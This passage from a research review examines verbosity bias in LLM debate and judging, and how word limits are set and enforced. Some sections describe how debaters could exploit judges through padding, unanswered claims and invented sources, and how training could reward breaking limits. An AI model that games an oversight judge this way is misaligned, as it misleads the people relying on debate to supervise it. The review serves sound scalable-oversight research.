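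Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of the number of claims more directly by rewriting specific answers as vague ones that made many broad claims. For example, one vague answer said that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being, while the original explained how exercise reduces visceral fat and the risk of diabetes. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, and they chose the vague answer more often than people did.

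If failing to check is the cause, judges that reason before deciding might have less of the bias, though a judge can write a lot of reasoning without checking anything. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally less biased, but the pattern doesn't hold well for length, where their edits changed 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 22.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't list among the reasoning models. Soumik's instruction to reason step by step also increased four of five judges' preference for padding.

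A better test would keep the word count fixed, vary the number of unsupported claims, and record whether the judge checked them. If this explanation is right, extra claims would help a debater even at equal length, but would help less if the judge could run the code or look up the source.

### Unanswered claims and hidden texts

In a debate, a long turn also gives the opponent more to answer. Suppose a claim takes 15 words to make and 30 words to rebut. A debater who writes 600 words can make 40 claims, and an opponent who writes 150 words can rebut only five of them. If the judge treats silence as agreement, the first debater gets credit for 35 claims that may all be false. When debaters write simultaneously, neither can answer anything the other says in the last round.

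Elasky and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this idea. When the judge sees only the critic's opening, the proposer hasn't had a chance to answer any objections. If unanswered objections count against the proposer, adding the later speeches should change some verdicts from rejecting the solution to accepting it. For the three judges that checked consistently, the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For Qwen3-4B, 104 of 988 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance, and 28 changed the other way.

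The result for Qwen3-4B fits the explanation, but some of the shift in debate may come simply from the judge hearing more from the proposer. That judge also became more likely to accept a solution when a consultant defended it and there were no objections to answer, with 126 verdicts moving towards acceptance and 70 away from it. Elasky and colleagues didn't track which claims went unanswered, so the result is weak evidence for the explanation. A cleaner experiment would replace the rebuttal to one claim with neutral text of the same length and test whether the verdict changes.

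Hiding the source text from the judge could create a preference for length in a different way. In the Tangier debate, the judge couldn't read the story. Suppose debater B had added five more genuine quotes about tourists. Someone who knew the story could dismiss them as irrelevant, but the judge would only know that they were genuine. The judge could reasonably give them some weight, even though they have no bearing on the right answer.

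Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judgement error, in which a judge gets quality wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, from a bias, in which an irrelevant feature changes the verdict. A judge that can't see the source text may be making an error that looks like verbosity bias. If so, its preference for longer text should shrink when it can read the source. Lack of access can't be the only cause, though, because judges also preferred padded text in tests that hid nothing from them.

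### Which causes a word limit could address

A word limit works best against a preference for length itself, whether or not that preference comes from training data, because the preference can't affect a choice between turns of equal length. But it can still affect the verdict if one debater uses all 150 words allowed and the other uses only 100.

A limit also reduces the number of unanswered claims. In the example above, if both debaters have 150 words, the first can make ten claims and the second can rebut five, which leaves five unanswered instead of 35. That is still half of the first debater's claims, and a tighter limit on both sides wouldn't change the proportion.

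If the judge favours text that seems more informative, debaters under a word limit can still appeal to that preference by fitting more detail into each sentence. In debates about a text the judge can't see, a word limit reduces the number of irrelevant quotes but doesn't help the judge recognise them.

A word limit probably helps least with a judge's failure to check claims. The four vague claims about exercise take only a dozen words, so a debater can fit many more into a 150-word turn. Elasky and colleagues gave every speech a fixed budget, and two of their five judges still checked far less often when a critic was present. A more capable judge, or a tool that tests claims automatically, would address this cause more directly.

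## Evidence that longer arguments win debates

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges that compare single answers. Khan and colleagues tested length in debates and, based on the result, recommended word limits to other researchers.

### A gain that could have been length

The rewritten arguments described earlier prompted the experiment, because they won more often but were also much longer. Debaters rewrote them using critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that can read the story writes several critiques of a draft, and another model picks the most helpful one for the debater to use.

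The arguments grew because debaters added material in response to critiques. For example, a critic might point out a useful quote that the debater had overlooked. When critiques had five bullet points, debaters acted on all five and ignored the word count in their instructions, so the researchers cut critiques to two.

To see how much length mattered, Khan and colleagues varied it directly.

### The tournament

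Six debaters played a tournament on 291 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater was either Claude 2.1 or GPT-4-Turbo with an instruction to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Over three rounds, a debater writes about 900 words with a 300-word target and about 300 with a 100-word target.

The debaters in the paper compete in a Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess in which each debater meets opponents with similar records and never plays the same one twice. Each of the six debaters plays three matches, against three of the other five. In each match, the debaters argue every question from both sides, for a total of 582 debates. The 100-word and 300-word versions of a model may never meet, but their Elo ratings can still be compared through the opponents they share.

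Debaters' Elo ratings rose notably with word count. Both models competed at all three lengths, so the rise can't be due to a stronger model writing the longer arguments, or to GPT-4-Turbo favouring its own writing. Every debater argued both sides, so those who wrote more didn't get easier answers to defend. This is good evidence that, with this judge, a debater could win more debates just by following an instruction to write more.

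The models often missed their target lengths. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, so some of its "100-word" arguments were nearly as long as its "200-word" ones. Such overlap usually makes an effect look smaller, so a true 100-word difference may give a larger advantage than it appears to in the ratings. After seeing these results, Khan and colleagues adopted the strict limit described in the next section.

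### What the Elo ratings leave open

Khan and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. They also write that judges favour longer arguments, "even lower quality and less persuasive arguments". The tournament doesn't establish either claim, because Elo doesn't measure truthfulness or quality. The paper also defines persuasiveness by win rate, so by that definition the longer arguments were more persuasive.

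The longer arguments may also have contained better evidence. The judge couldn't read the story, and a 300-word argument has room for more quotes than a 100-word one. Other results in the same paper suggest that quotes matter a lot:

- Within each model family, stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and stronger debaters also tended to use longer ones.
- When debaters could submit only quotes, the judge was much more accurate than when they submitted quotes and arguments together. When they could submit only arguments, it was less accurate.
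- The researchers reviewed the debates in which human judges had picked the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the correct debater had chosen its quotes poorly.

Some of the longer arguments' advantage may therefore have been deserved. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that verbosity bias is difficult to separate from argument quality. They say their impression that the judge gave longer arguments too much credit was qualitative.

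Researchers could isolate the effect of padding by expanding finished 100-word arguments to 300 words without adding quotes or claims. They could then enter the original, the padded version and a 300-word version with new quotes against the same opponents. If the padded version gained as much Elo as the one with new quotes, the judge would be rewarding length. If only the version with new quotes gained, the original tournament would mostly have measured the value of evidence.

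The tournament also doesn't show whether longer arguments made the judge less accurate. Each debater's rating averages its results from arguing for correct and incorrect answers, so a higher rating means length helped on average. Length could have helped the wrong side more, the right side more, or both equally. In the earlier example of debaters X and Y, a length bias worth 91 Elo points reduced accuracy by only two percentage points.

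In their main tournament, Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones, and found that debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. Comparing these two ratings at 100, 200 and 300 words would show which side gains more from extra length. If the rating for correct answers rose faster, longer debates could even make the judge more accurate.

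These results are about models from 2023. Soumik's tests showed that newer judges differ widely in how they treat padding, so repeating the tournament with a current judge could produce a smaller rise in Elo, or none.

### Both sides under the same limit

Khan and colleagues' tournament let one side write more than the other, but Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave both sides the same word limit and raised it from 30 to 300 in steps of 30. Their questions come from TruthfulQA, a set that many people answer wrongly, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One debater explained the correct answer neutrally, and the other argued forcefully for a false one. Each wrote a single turn with no chance to reply. A judge then picked an answer and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the experiment with five open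 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each playing all three roles in its own debates.

Their main measure gives more weight to errors that the judge makes confidently:

$$\frac{\text{total confidence in wrong verdicts}}{\text{total confidence in all verdicts}}$$

The confidence in each verdict is the judge's own rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, times the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

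For most models, this measure was lowest when the limit was 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, Mistral 7B made more confident errors again. The measure had also drifted back up for two other models by 300 words, but it stayed low for Phi-4 14B. Extra length therefore helped the true side at first, then helped the false side with some judges. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that 30 to 60 words are too few to explain the truth, while more than 200 leave room for emotive language that sways the judge.

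The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either half directly. The word limit was only a maximum, and the neutral model was also told to be concise. At a limit of 300 words, the persuasive model may have written much more than its opponent, in which case the later rise in errors could reflect that difference in length. The false side was also told to be emotional and never express doubt, so length and style may both have contributed.

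The measure also depends on the judge's confidence, so it can change when the number of errors doesn't. Suppose a judge gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. If it is equally confident in every verdict, the measure is 30%. If its confidence is 0.8 when it is wrong and 0.6 when it is right, the measure is 24/(24 + 42), or 36%. Some of the variation with length may therefore come from changes in confidence. Two of the five judges became less confident in their wrong verdicts as the arguments grew longer, which would lower the measure even if they made the same number of errors.

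### Longer arguments from the false side only

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model answer multiple-choice questions after reading the opinions of five advisers. Four advisers tried to answer correctly and gave their reasons in one sentence. The fifth was told to argue for a specific wrong answer, inventing sources if necessary. Only this adviser's argument varied in length, from one sentence to three paragraphs. The average length rose from roughly 30–60 words to 120–290, depending on the task and model.

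They call this a dominant speaker effect, after the finding that people who talk more in a group often have more influence. The table shows the accuracy of the model that made the final decision. In each column, the advisers and the deciding model are the same version of Qwen2.5. The first four rows come from BBQ, a test of social bias in which a short passage either identifies the right person or leaves the answer unknown.

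| Questions | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, answer unknown | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Gender, answer in the passage | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Race, answer unknown | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Race, answer in the passage | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 38.8% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
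| Whether to use a tool | 57.8% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Which tool to use | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The clearest effect is in the 14B model's answers to questions whose passage contained the answer, where accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. On the gender questions, accuracy also followed the word count fairly closely:

| Length requested | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
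| One sentence | 53 | 81.4% |
| Three sentences | 76 | 79.8% |
| One paragraph | 111 | 77.2% |
| Five sentences | 117 | 77.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 254 | 71.9% |

Elsewhere the effect was small or absent. On MMLU-Pro, the longest argument reduced the 14B model's correct answers by only 10 out of 1,400 and the 7B model's by 27. The 7B model even did slightly better on both sets of BBQ questions with a stated answer when the false argument had three sentences instead of one.

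When the answer was unknown, length had almost no effect on the 14B model, possibly because it already tends to answer "unknown". Without any advisers, it got 99.3% of the gender questions right when "unknown" was correct, but only 83.4% when the passage identified someone. A long argument that the passage doesn't contain enough information would strengthen that tendency. In one example, a passage described a man who had just started counselling and a woman who was an experienced therapist. A five-sentence argument led the 14B model to answer that it couldn't tell which of them provided counselling, although several other advisers had correctly named the woman. If this explanation is right, length helps a false argument most when the judge is already inclined to accept its conclusion.

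Ko and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to long false arguments, since the 14B model lost more accuracy on the questions with a stated answer. But its false adviser was also a 14B model, and wrote 254 words on the gender questions, compared with 175 from the 7B adviser. The 14B judge therefore faced a longer and probably better-written argument. Comparing the two models as judges would require showing them the same arguments.

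They also suggest that one long argument can reduce accuracy as much as adding more false advisers. This is roughly true for the 7B model, whose accuracy on the gender questions with a stated answer fell to 74.0% with one long false argument and 73.7% with two short ones. For the 14B model, a second false adviser reduced accuracy much more, to 65.1%, compared with 71.9% for one long argument.

In this experiment, longer text could only help the false side, because the correct advisers always wrote one sentence. A longer correct argument might have helped just as much. The false adviser could also fill the extra space with invented evidence, so the result doesn't separate the effect of padding from the effect of that evidence. The advisers couldn't respond to each other, whereas a debater could point out that a source was invented.

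### Extra length for either side

In their study of human judges, Liu and colleagues gave the longer argument to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. The 11.1-point shift towards the verbose side combines both kinds of debate, so it doesn't show whether length helped true and false arguments equally.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The researchers planned for only five people to judge each of the 16 verbose debates, or about 80 people. Anchoring, another of the four biases, had the same planned number of judges, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to +20.4 points.

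The design may also exaggerate the advantage of length. Liu and colleagues gave the verbose side its extra supporting reason but left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never addressed the new reason. In a live debate, the opponent could have replied, but it would have had to use some of its own words to do so.

### Judges that debate each other

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second model could catch a judge's bias towards longer text. The models debate the verdict on two finished answers. A judge scores the answers, a critic challenges the scores, and the judge can then revise them. The critic's instructions encourage it to disagree.

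Ma and colleagues lengthened one of the two answers and measured how often the final verdict stayed the same. They followed a method from an earlier benchmark, CALM, for which human raters had checked that the added text barely improved the answers. They lengthened the answer that people had rejected in the 439 pairs from CALM, and the second answer in the 480 pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the judge and the critic were the same model.

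| Model | MT-Bench, judge alone | MT-Bench, after one round | CALM, judge alone | CALM, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73.6% | 65.4% | 73.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 72.0% | 66.5% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.6% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

Across all pairings of judge and critic, consistency fell by about 8 percentage points after the first round, and two more rounds didn't restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies verbosity bias.

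That conclusion doesn't follow from this measure, which counts every changed verdict, including changes to a tie or to the shorter answer. A critic that encourages the judge to reconsider could make verdicts less stable regardless of length. Consistency also fell in the tests of the three other biases, as we would expect if the debate made verdicts less stable in general. To rule this out, researchers could run the debate twice on the same unedited answers and count how many verdicts change. They could also report how many changes favoured the longer answer. Without those figures, the experiment can't show whether debate made longer text more likely to win, even on CALM, where the longer answer was the worse one.

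Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads several judges' verdicts before giving a final one. Its consistency was slightly lower than a single judge's when it selected one of those verdicts, and showed no statistically significant difference when it wrote its own. In both versions, lengthening an answer still changed roughly a quarter of the verdicts, so a word limit is probably still needed even with more judges.

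## How a word limit on each turn is set and enforced

In several debate studies, researchers only ask the debater to keep its turns short. They could also discard turns that are too long, cut them down, or train the debater not to write them.

### Asking for a word count

In their prompt, Khan and colleagues tell each debater not to exceed 100 words, and add that this is about the length of a short paragraph and one quote. They also ban closing summaries, which they considered a waste of words. They state the limit early in the prompt and repeat it just before the debater writes, because they found the reminder essential for keeping lengths consistent.

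Turn lengths still vary a lot when the limit is only requested. GPT-4-Turbo kept fairly close to the requested length, but Claude 2.1's overshoots of 70 words mean that a debater asked for 100 words could write 170 while its opponent wrote 100. If the judge favours longer turns, the model that is worse at following the instruction gets the advantage.

Some of these misses are probably accidental, since a language model writes one token at a time and has no built-in word counter. Others come from competing instructions, such as the instruction mentioned earlier to write five-point critiques.

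Best-of-N selection can turn accidental misses of a word limit into systematic overruns. Kenton and colleagues asked for 150 words and had a model choose the most persuasive of four candidate arguments. Suppose the candidates have 120, 140, 160 and 210 words. If the model is biased towards longer arguments, it will tend to pick the 210-word one, which exceeds the limit by the most.

### Discarding turns outside a word band

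After looking at the spread of word counts, Khan and colleagues kept asking debaters for 100 words but accepted only arguments of 70 to 150. They asked consultants for 200 words and accepted 140 to 300. They enforced these ranges by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidates and a program discards any outside the range. The scoring model then picks the most persuasive of the remaining arguments, so a debater's 210-word candidate can't win by being long.

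Setting a minimum of 70 words per turn as well as a maximum of 150 limits how much the debaters' turns can differ in length. Without the minimum, one debater could write 20 words against an opponent's 150. With it, one side can write at most 150/70, or about 2.1 times as much as the other. Over three rounds, one side could still write 450 words to the other's 210.

A narrower band would reduce this difference. In an earlier experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues accepted short arguments only if they had 80 to 110 words, so the longer argument could be at most about 1.4 times the length of the shorter one. But a narrower band rejects more candidates, so the debater has to write more of them.

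The minimum probably also catches some refusals to argue for a wrong answer, which may be only a sentence or two.

The prompt forbids more than 100 words, but the program accepts up to 150, so a debater that goes over the stated limit can write up to 50% more than one that keeps to it. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to 100 words, so it may have left space unused that other models filled. Researchers could remove this advantage by putting the true maximum in the prompt, but they would then have to reject more arguments that ran slightly over.

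### Cutting turns down

Sometimes too few candidates fall within the band. Khan and colleagues then use some of the rejected ones and cut those that are too long. With best-of-16, the procedure works like this:

1. The scoring model needs 16 arguments to choose from. The debater writes three candidates for each, which makes 48.
2. A program keeps the candidates that contain a properly labelled argument of 70 to 150 words.
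3. If at least 16 pass, the program doesn't truncate anything.
4. If only 12 pass, the program takes the first four rejected candidates, cuts any that are too long, and adds all four to the 12.
5. The scoring model picks the most persuasive argument, which goes into the debate.

A debate has six turns, and best-of-16 debaters write three candidates for each of the 16 arguments they choose from, so the two debaters write 288 candidates per debate. Three was presumably a reasonable compromise between cost and the chance of getting enough valid arguments. Khan and colleagues say it maximised that chance, but a fourth candidate would raise it further.

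The program needs rejected candidates more often when fewer candidates pass. The table gives the chance of a shortage in a single turn for three invented pass rates, assuming each candidate passes or fails independently.

| Share of candidates that pass | One argument needed (3 candidates) | Best-of-16 (48 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 34% | 64% |

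The larger pool makes a shortage rare if half the candidates pass, but a shortage becomes likely if fewer than a third pass, because 48 candidates then yield fewer than 16 valid ones on average.

A shortage does less harm with best-of-16, however, because the scoring model can still choose an argument that passed. A debater without best-of-N has no other argument to use, so the rejected one goes into the debate. At a pass rate of 50%, this would happen at least once in about 55% of debates.

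Truncation makes the maximum strict, but it can't lengthen an argument that is too short, so the minimum isn't strict. If the program uses a rejected candidate of 50 words, that argument enters the pool unchanged. The program takes rejected candidates in the order they appear, so it may use a short one even when it could have cut a long one to fit.

Truncation also removes whatever comes last, which may be the evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, told GPT-3.5 debaters that they had a hard limit of 100 words, but enforced only a 500-character cap on each debater's output. That is roughly 80 words, so the cap would usually take effect first.

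In the published transcripts, many turns stop in the middle of a sentence. In one debate, about why an article on the publisher Condé Nast lists so many prices, both debaters spent nearly 50 words in each of the last three rounds thanking the judge and restating their answers. They then began the same quotation, but all six turns stopped before it ended, so the judge never saw how either debater meant to use it.

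Khan and colleagues handle quotations more carefully. If the word limit cuts a quotation short, their program closes it so that the quote checker can still verify what remains. But a partial quotation can mislead. If a character says "I stole the money, or so they claim" and the cut comes after "money", the checker marks the remaining words as verified because they still match the story exactly.

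The program also ends each truncated argument with an ellipsis and the word "truncated" in capitals. The judge's instructions explain the labels for verified and unverified quotes, but not this mark. A judge might think the debater broke a rule, or assume the missing text contained more evidence. Either reaction could change the verdict. Researchers could test this by having the judge read the same truncated debates with and without the mark.

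### Penalising length during training

Discarding or cutting turns controls what the judge reads but doesn't change the debater. Researchers who train a debater can include the limit in its reward. For example, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, rewarded debaters with the judge's confidence in their answer. A simple length penalty could be subtracted from such a reward:

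$$\text{reward} = p - \lambda \max(0,\; w - L)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's confidence in the debater's answer, $w$ is the number of words in the turn, $L$ is the word limit, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each word over the limit.

Suppose the limit is 150 words and the penalty is 0.002 per extra word. A 200-word turn then loses 0.1. If the extra 50 words raise the judge's confidence from 0.50 to 0.65, the debater still gains 0.05 overall, so training will encourage it to break the limit. With a penalty of 0.005 per extra word, the same turn loses 0.25, which leaves the debater 0.10 worse off than if it had kept to the limit.

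The penalty per word has to be larger than the amount each extra word can raise the judge's confidence in the debater. Researchers may not know that amount in advance, and it could change as the debater gets better at exploiting the judge.

A stricter rule gives the debater no reward for any turn over the limit, so it never gains by exceeding the limit. But if nearly all turns are too long early in training, the debater gets almost no reward and has little to learn from. A gradual penalty avoids this because a turn that is slightly too long still scores better than one that is far too long.

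Neither rule discourages debaters from using all their allowed words. If the judge favours length, training would probably push both sides close to 150 words. Their turns would then at least be similar in length, which a maximum alone doesn't guarantee for untrained debaters.

### Equal reading in debate and consultancy

Word limits also equalise how much the judge reads in each protocol. Khan and colleagues therefore allow two debaters 150 words each per round and a single consultant 300, so the judge reads at most 900 words over three rounds in either protocol.

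The consultant's requested length and minimum are also double the debater's, so the totals match if everyone writes the requested length (600 words) or the minimum (420 words). The match isn't exact, because the judge's questions to the consultant add some text. The 900-word budget is a ceiling, and transcripts may often be closer to 600 words.

In Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments with human judges, the word limits left debate transcripts longer than consultancy transcripts, so debate might have outperformed consultancy only because of the extra length. They tested this explanation in Experiment 6, in December 2023, by limiting debaters to 150 words per turn and consultants to 300. They collected 318 judgements on 16 questions. Judges read finished transcripts and couldn't ask questions.

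Debate still produced more correct verdicts than consultancy, so longer transcripts can't fully explain its advantage. But the experiment doesn't show how much length contributed to the earlier results, because Khan and colleagues also changed the debaters' prompt and used new questions.

Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and consultants the same limit of 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, their judges read up to 900 words in a debate but at most 450 from a consultant, so length could account for some of debate's lead over consultancy. But judge accuracy didn't change significantly when they cut both protocols to one round, which left judges far less to read. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lead.

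Debate and consultancy can have the same total word limit but divide it differently between the two answers. In a debate the judge reads up to 450 words for each side, while in consultancy it reads up to 900 words for one side and none for the other. Arnesen and colleagues addressed this with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both cases together. Each consultant gives two speeches, as do the debaters in their debates, so the judge reads four speeches in both protocols.

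Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's lead in that experiment seems to come from the judge reading a case for each answer, or just reading more, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. Equalising the total number of words can't separate these explanations, but giving the judge both cases without the replies at least isolates the effect of the replies.

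### Limits in other studies

Some researchers set word limits for reasons other than countering verbosity bias. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told debaters to stay within 100 words per turn to keep human judges paying attention.

| Study | Limit per turn | Form of the limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters per debater, 1,500 per consultant | Maximum number of characters | Equal reading in both protocols |
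| Khan and colleagues | 70–150 words per debater, 140–300 per consultant | Request, rejection sampling and truncation | Verbosity bias and equal reading |
| Kenton and colleagues | 150 words for debaters and consultants | Request | Verbosity bias |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 words per debater | Unenforced request, with a separate cap on output | Rule adapted from Michael and colleagues' prompts |
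| Carro and colleagues | 100 words per debater | Request | Human judges' attention |

Similar numbers in the table can mean different things. Khan and colleagues set a maximum of 150 words but ask for only 100, while Kenton and colleagues ask for 150. If debaters in both studies wrote roughly what the prompt requested, Kenton and colleagues' turns were about 50% longer.

A stated word limit doesn't reliably show how much the judge read or whether the two sides wrote equal amounts. Researchers could also report the average number of words each side wrote and the share of turns that broke the limit.

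### What counts towards the limit

Token limits are the easiest to enforce, because software can stop the model after a set number of tokens. But the turn may then end mid-sentence. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit can allow one debater more words than another.

Word limits are easier for people to check than character limits, but they work badly for mathematics and code, where a long formula without spaces may count as one word. Character limits avoid this problem but favor debaters that use short words. At about six characters per word, including the space, Michael and colleagues' limit of 750 characters allows roughly 125 words.

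Researchers also have to decide whether quotations count toward the word limit. If they don't, a debater can make its turn much longer by quoting more of the story, but if they do, quoting leaves less room to explain why the quote matters. Khan and colleagues count quotations, since their program measures the whole argument. This could discourage longer quotes, which stronger debaters in their experiments tended to use.

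Chen and colleagues also counted quoted words towards their 100-word limit and set a separate limit on quotations, but that limit was also 100 words, so it added almost nothing. A quotation limit of 50 words would have forced debaters to leave room for explanation.

Word limits usually don't cover hidden reasoning. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters plan each argument in a section the judge never sees, and the limit applies only to the argument itself. Khan and colleagues also ask the critic for 150 words but don't enforce this, because the judge doesn't read critiques.

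Leaving hidden reasoning out of the word limit makes sense if the aim is to control what the judge reads, but it lets two debaters with turns of equal length write very different amounts. When Khan and colleagues added a planning section to the prompt, the Elo ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo rose significantly. A best-of-16 debater writes 48 candidates for an argument no longer than its opponent's. To compare two models on equal terms, researchers would also need to match how much each one writes before the judge sees anything.

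## Whether word limits remove the preference when debaters are not trained

A word limit shortens the debaters' turns but doesn't change the judge's preference for length. If GPT-4-Turbo tends to pick a 300-word argument over a 100-word one, it will keep that tendency under a 150-word limit, but no argument it judges will be 300 words long. Its preference can affect verdicts only through the smaller length differences the limit allows. Residual length preference is the effect of length on verdicts among arguments that obey the limit.

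Most debate experiments use untrained debaters, which are models prompted to debate but not trained on the verdicts. Their turns still vary in length within the word limit.

### What Khan and colleagues tested

Khan and colleagues say they applied strict word limits to mitigate verbosity bias. In a summary of their results, they write that this bias and two others "could be mitigated". That could mean the judge no longer has the bias, or only that the bias does less damage. Their evidence differs for each bias.

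The judge was also biased in that it tended to believe quotes the quote checker had marked as unverified. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt and tested it on 150 questions by relabelling one debater's verified quotes as unverified. This barely changed accuracy with the old prompt, but with the new one, accuracy was low when they relabelled the correct debater's quotes and high when they relabelled the wrong debater's. This is good evidence that the judge itself had changed.

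The remaining bias was a preference for answers in a certain position. Having the judge read each debate in both orders cancels the effect on average but does not remove the preference itself.

They measured judges' preference for longer arguments before introducing the limit, in the tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, but don't report a similar measurement afterwards. They show how many words debaters wrote within the band of 70 to 150, but don't compare those counts with the verdicts. Their results therefore show that the limit removed large differences in length, but not whether a 140-word argument still has an unfair advantage over an 80-word one.

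Kenton and colleagues (2024) described their 150-word limit more cautiously, as a way to "potentially limit verbosity bias". They don't report testing its effect either.

### How much advantage the band could leave

Suppose that every extra 100 words per turn is worth 60 Elo points and that the effect is linear. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. If one debater writes 150 words in every turn and the other writes 70, the 80-word gap is worth 48 points, which gives the longer side a win rate of

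$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-48/400}} \approx 57\%$$

The table compares this with other gaps under the same assumptions.

| Words per turn | Gap | Elo advantage | Win rate of the longer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 against 100 | 200 | 120 | 67% |
| 150 against 70 | 80 | 48 | 57% |
| 110 against 80 | 30 | 18 | 53% |
| 110 against 100 | 10 | 6 | 51% |

In this example the band removes more than half of the longer side's advantage. But this result depends on how the advantage grows with length. If each doubling of length added 60 points, going from 70 to 150 words would add 66, for a win rate of 59%. If the judge ignored differences of less than 100 words, the longer side would have no advantage. We can't tell from the tournament which is closer to the truth, because its word targets started at 100 and were 100 apart.

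A 57% win rate would be enough to affect rankings. In the first round of Khan and colleagues' main tournament, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, no debater won more than about 58% of its debates against its opponent. Close results are normal in a Swiss tournament, but they make it easier for a small advantage to change the winner.

The band allows a gap of at most 80 words in each turn, and typical gaps were probably much smaller. If an 80-word gap appeared in only one of three turns, and each turn counted equally, it would add 16 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%.

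### Refined arguments and best-of-N selection

Critique-and-refinement still tended to produce longer arguments within Khan and colleagues' word band, so the limit reduced that confound without removing it.

The tournament rankings give some indirect evidence about whether the extra words helped. Three judges read the same debates, and the table shows how each ranked four of the 20 debaters.

| Debater | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
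|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 5th | 4th | 6th |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 and refinement | 8th | 5th | 4th |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 9th | 11th | 13th |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 and refinement | 7th | 6th | 5th |

As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo ranked its own refined arguments below its unrefined ones, so any remaining preference for length was too weak to outweigh other factors. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked both refined debaters above the unrefined ones, as we'd expect if weaker judges keep a stronger preference for length.

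Khan and colleagues suggest another explanation. Best-of-N may have done less well with the other judges because GPT-4-Turbo had chosen the arguments and the judges have different preferences. This fits the table less well, since the refined arguments also went through best-of-4 selection. But refinement may have added useful quotes, and it made debaters concede more often, which would lower their rank. Rankings alone can't separate these effects.

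Best-of-N selection could also favour longer arguments within the word limits. The scoring model in the main experiments was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the main judge, and like the judge it had no access to the story. It rated each candidate against a dummy opponent whose whole argument was an 11-word sentence claiming to have the best answer. If the judge prefers longer arguments, the scoring model probably does too.

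In an extreme case, where the scoring model always picks the longest of 16 candidates spread evenly between 70 and 150 words, the chosen argument would average about 145 words, compared with 110 for one picked at random. A real scoring model also responds to content. In one published example, two candidates of about 85 words each received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%, so the difference must have come from something other than length.

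GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to the 100-word target, so there is little sign of a large shift in length. Researchers could check directly by comparing the average length of the chosen arguments with that of the rejected candidates.

### Evidence from modest differences in length

Liu and colleagues' detective debates come closest to testing small differences in length, though they didn't use a word band. The plan for an ordinary debater had three sentences in its main argument and five in its rebuttal, while the plan for a verbose debater had five and seven. The verbose plan therefore had 1.5 times as many sentences (12 against eight), whereas a band of 70 to 150 words allows one turn to be 2.1 times as long as another.

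Even so, human verdicts shifted by an estimated 11.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3), so the true effect could be large or absent. The verbose side's extra reason may also have justified some of the shift.

Liu and colleagues also showed the debates to six language models. Each model judged four ordinary debates and 16 versions in which one side was verbose. In eight of the 16, the verbose side was the one the model had originally rejected. The table shows how often the model switched to that side.

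| Judge | Switches to the verbose side, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 |

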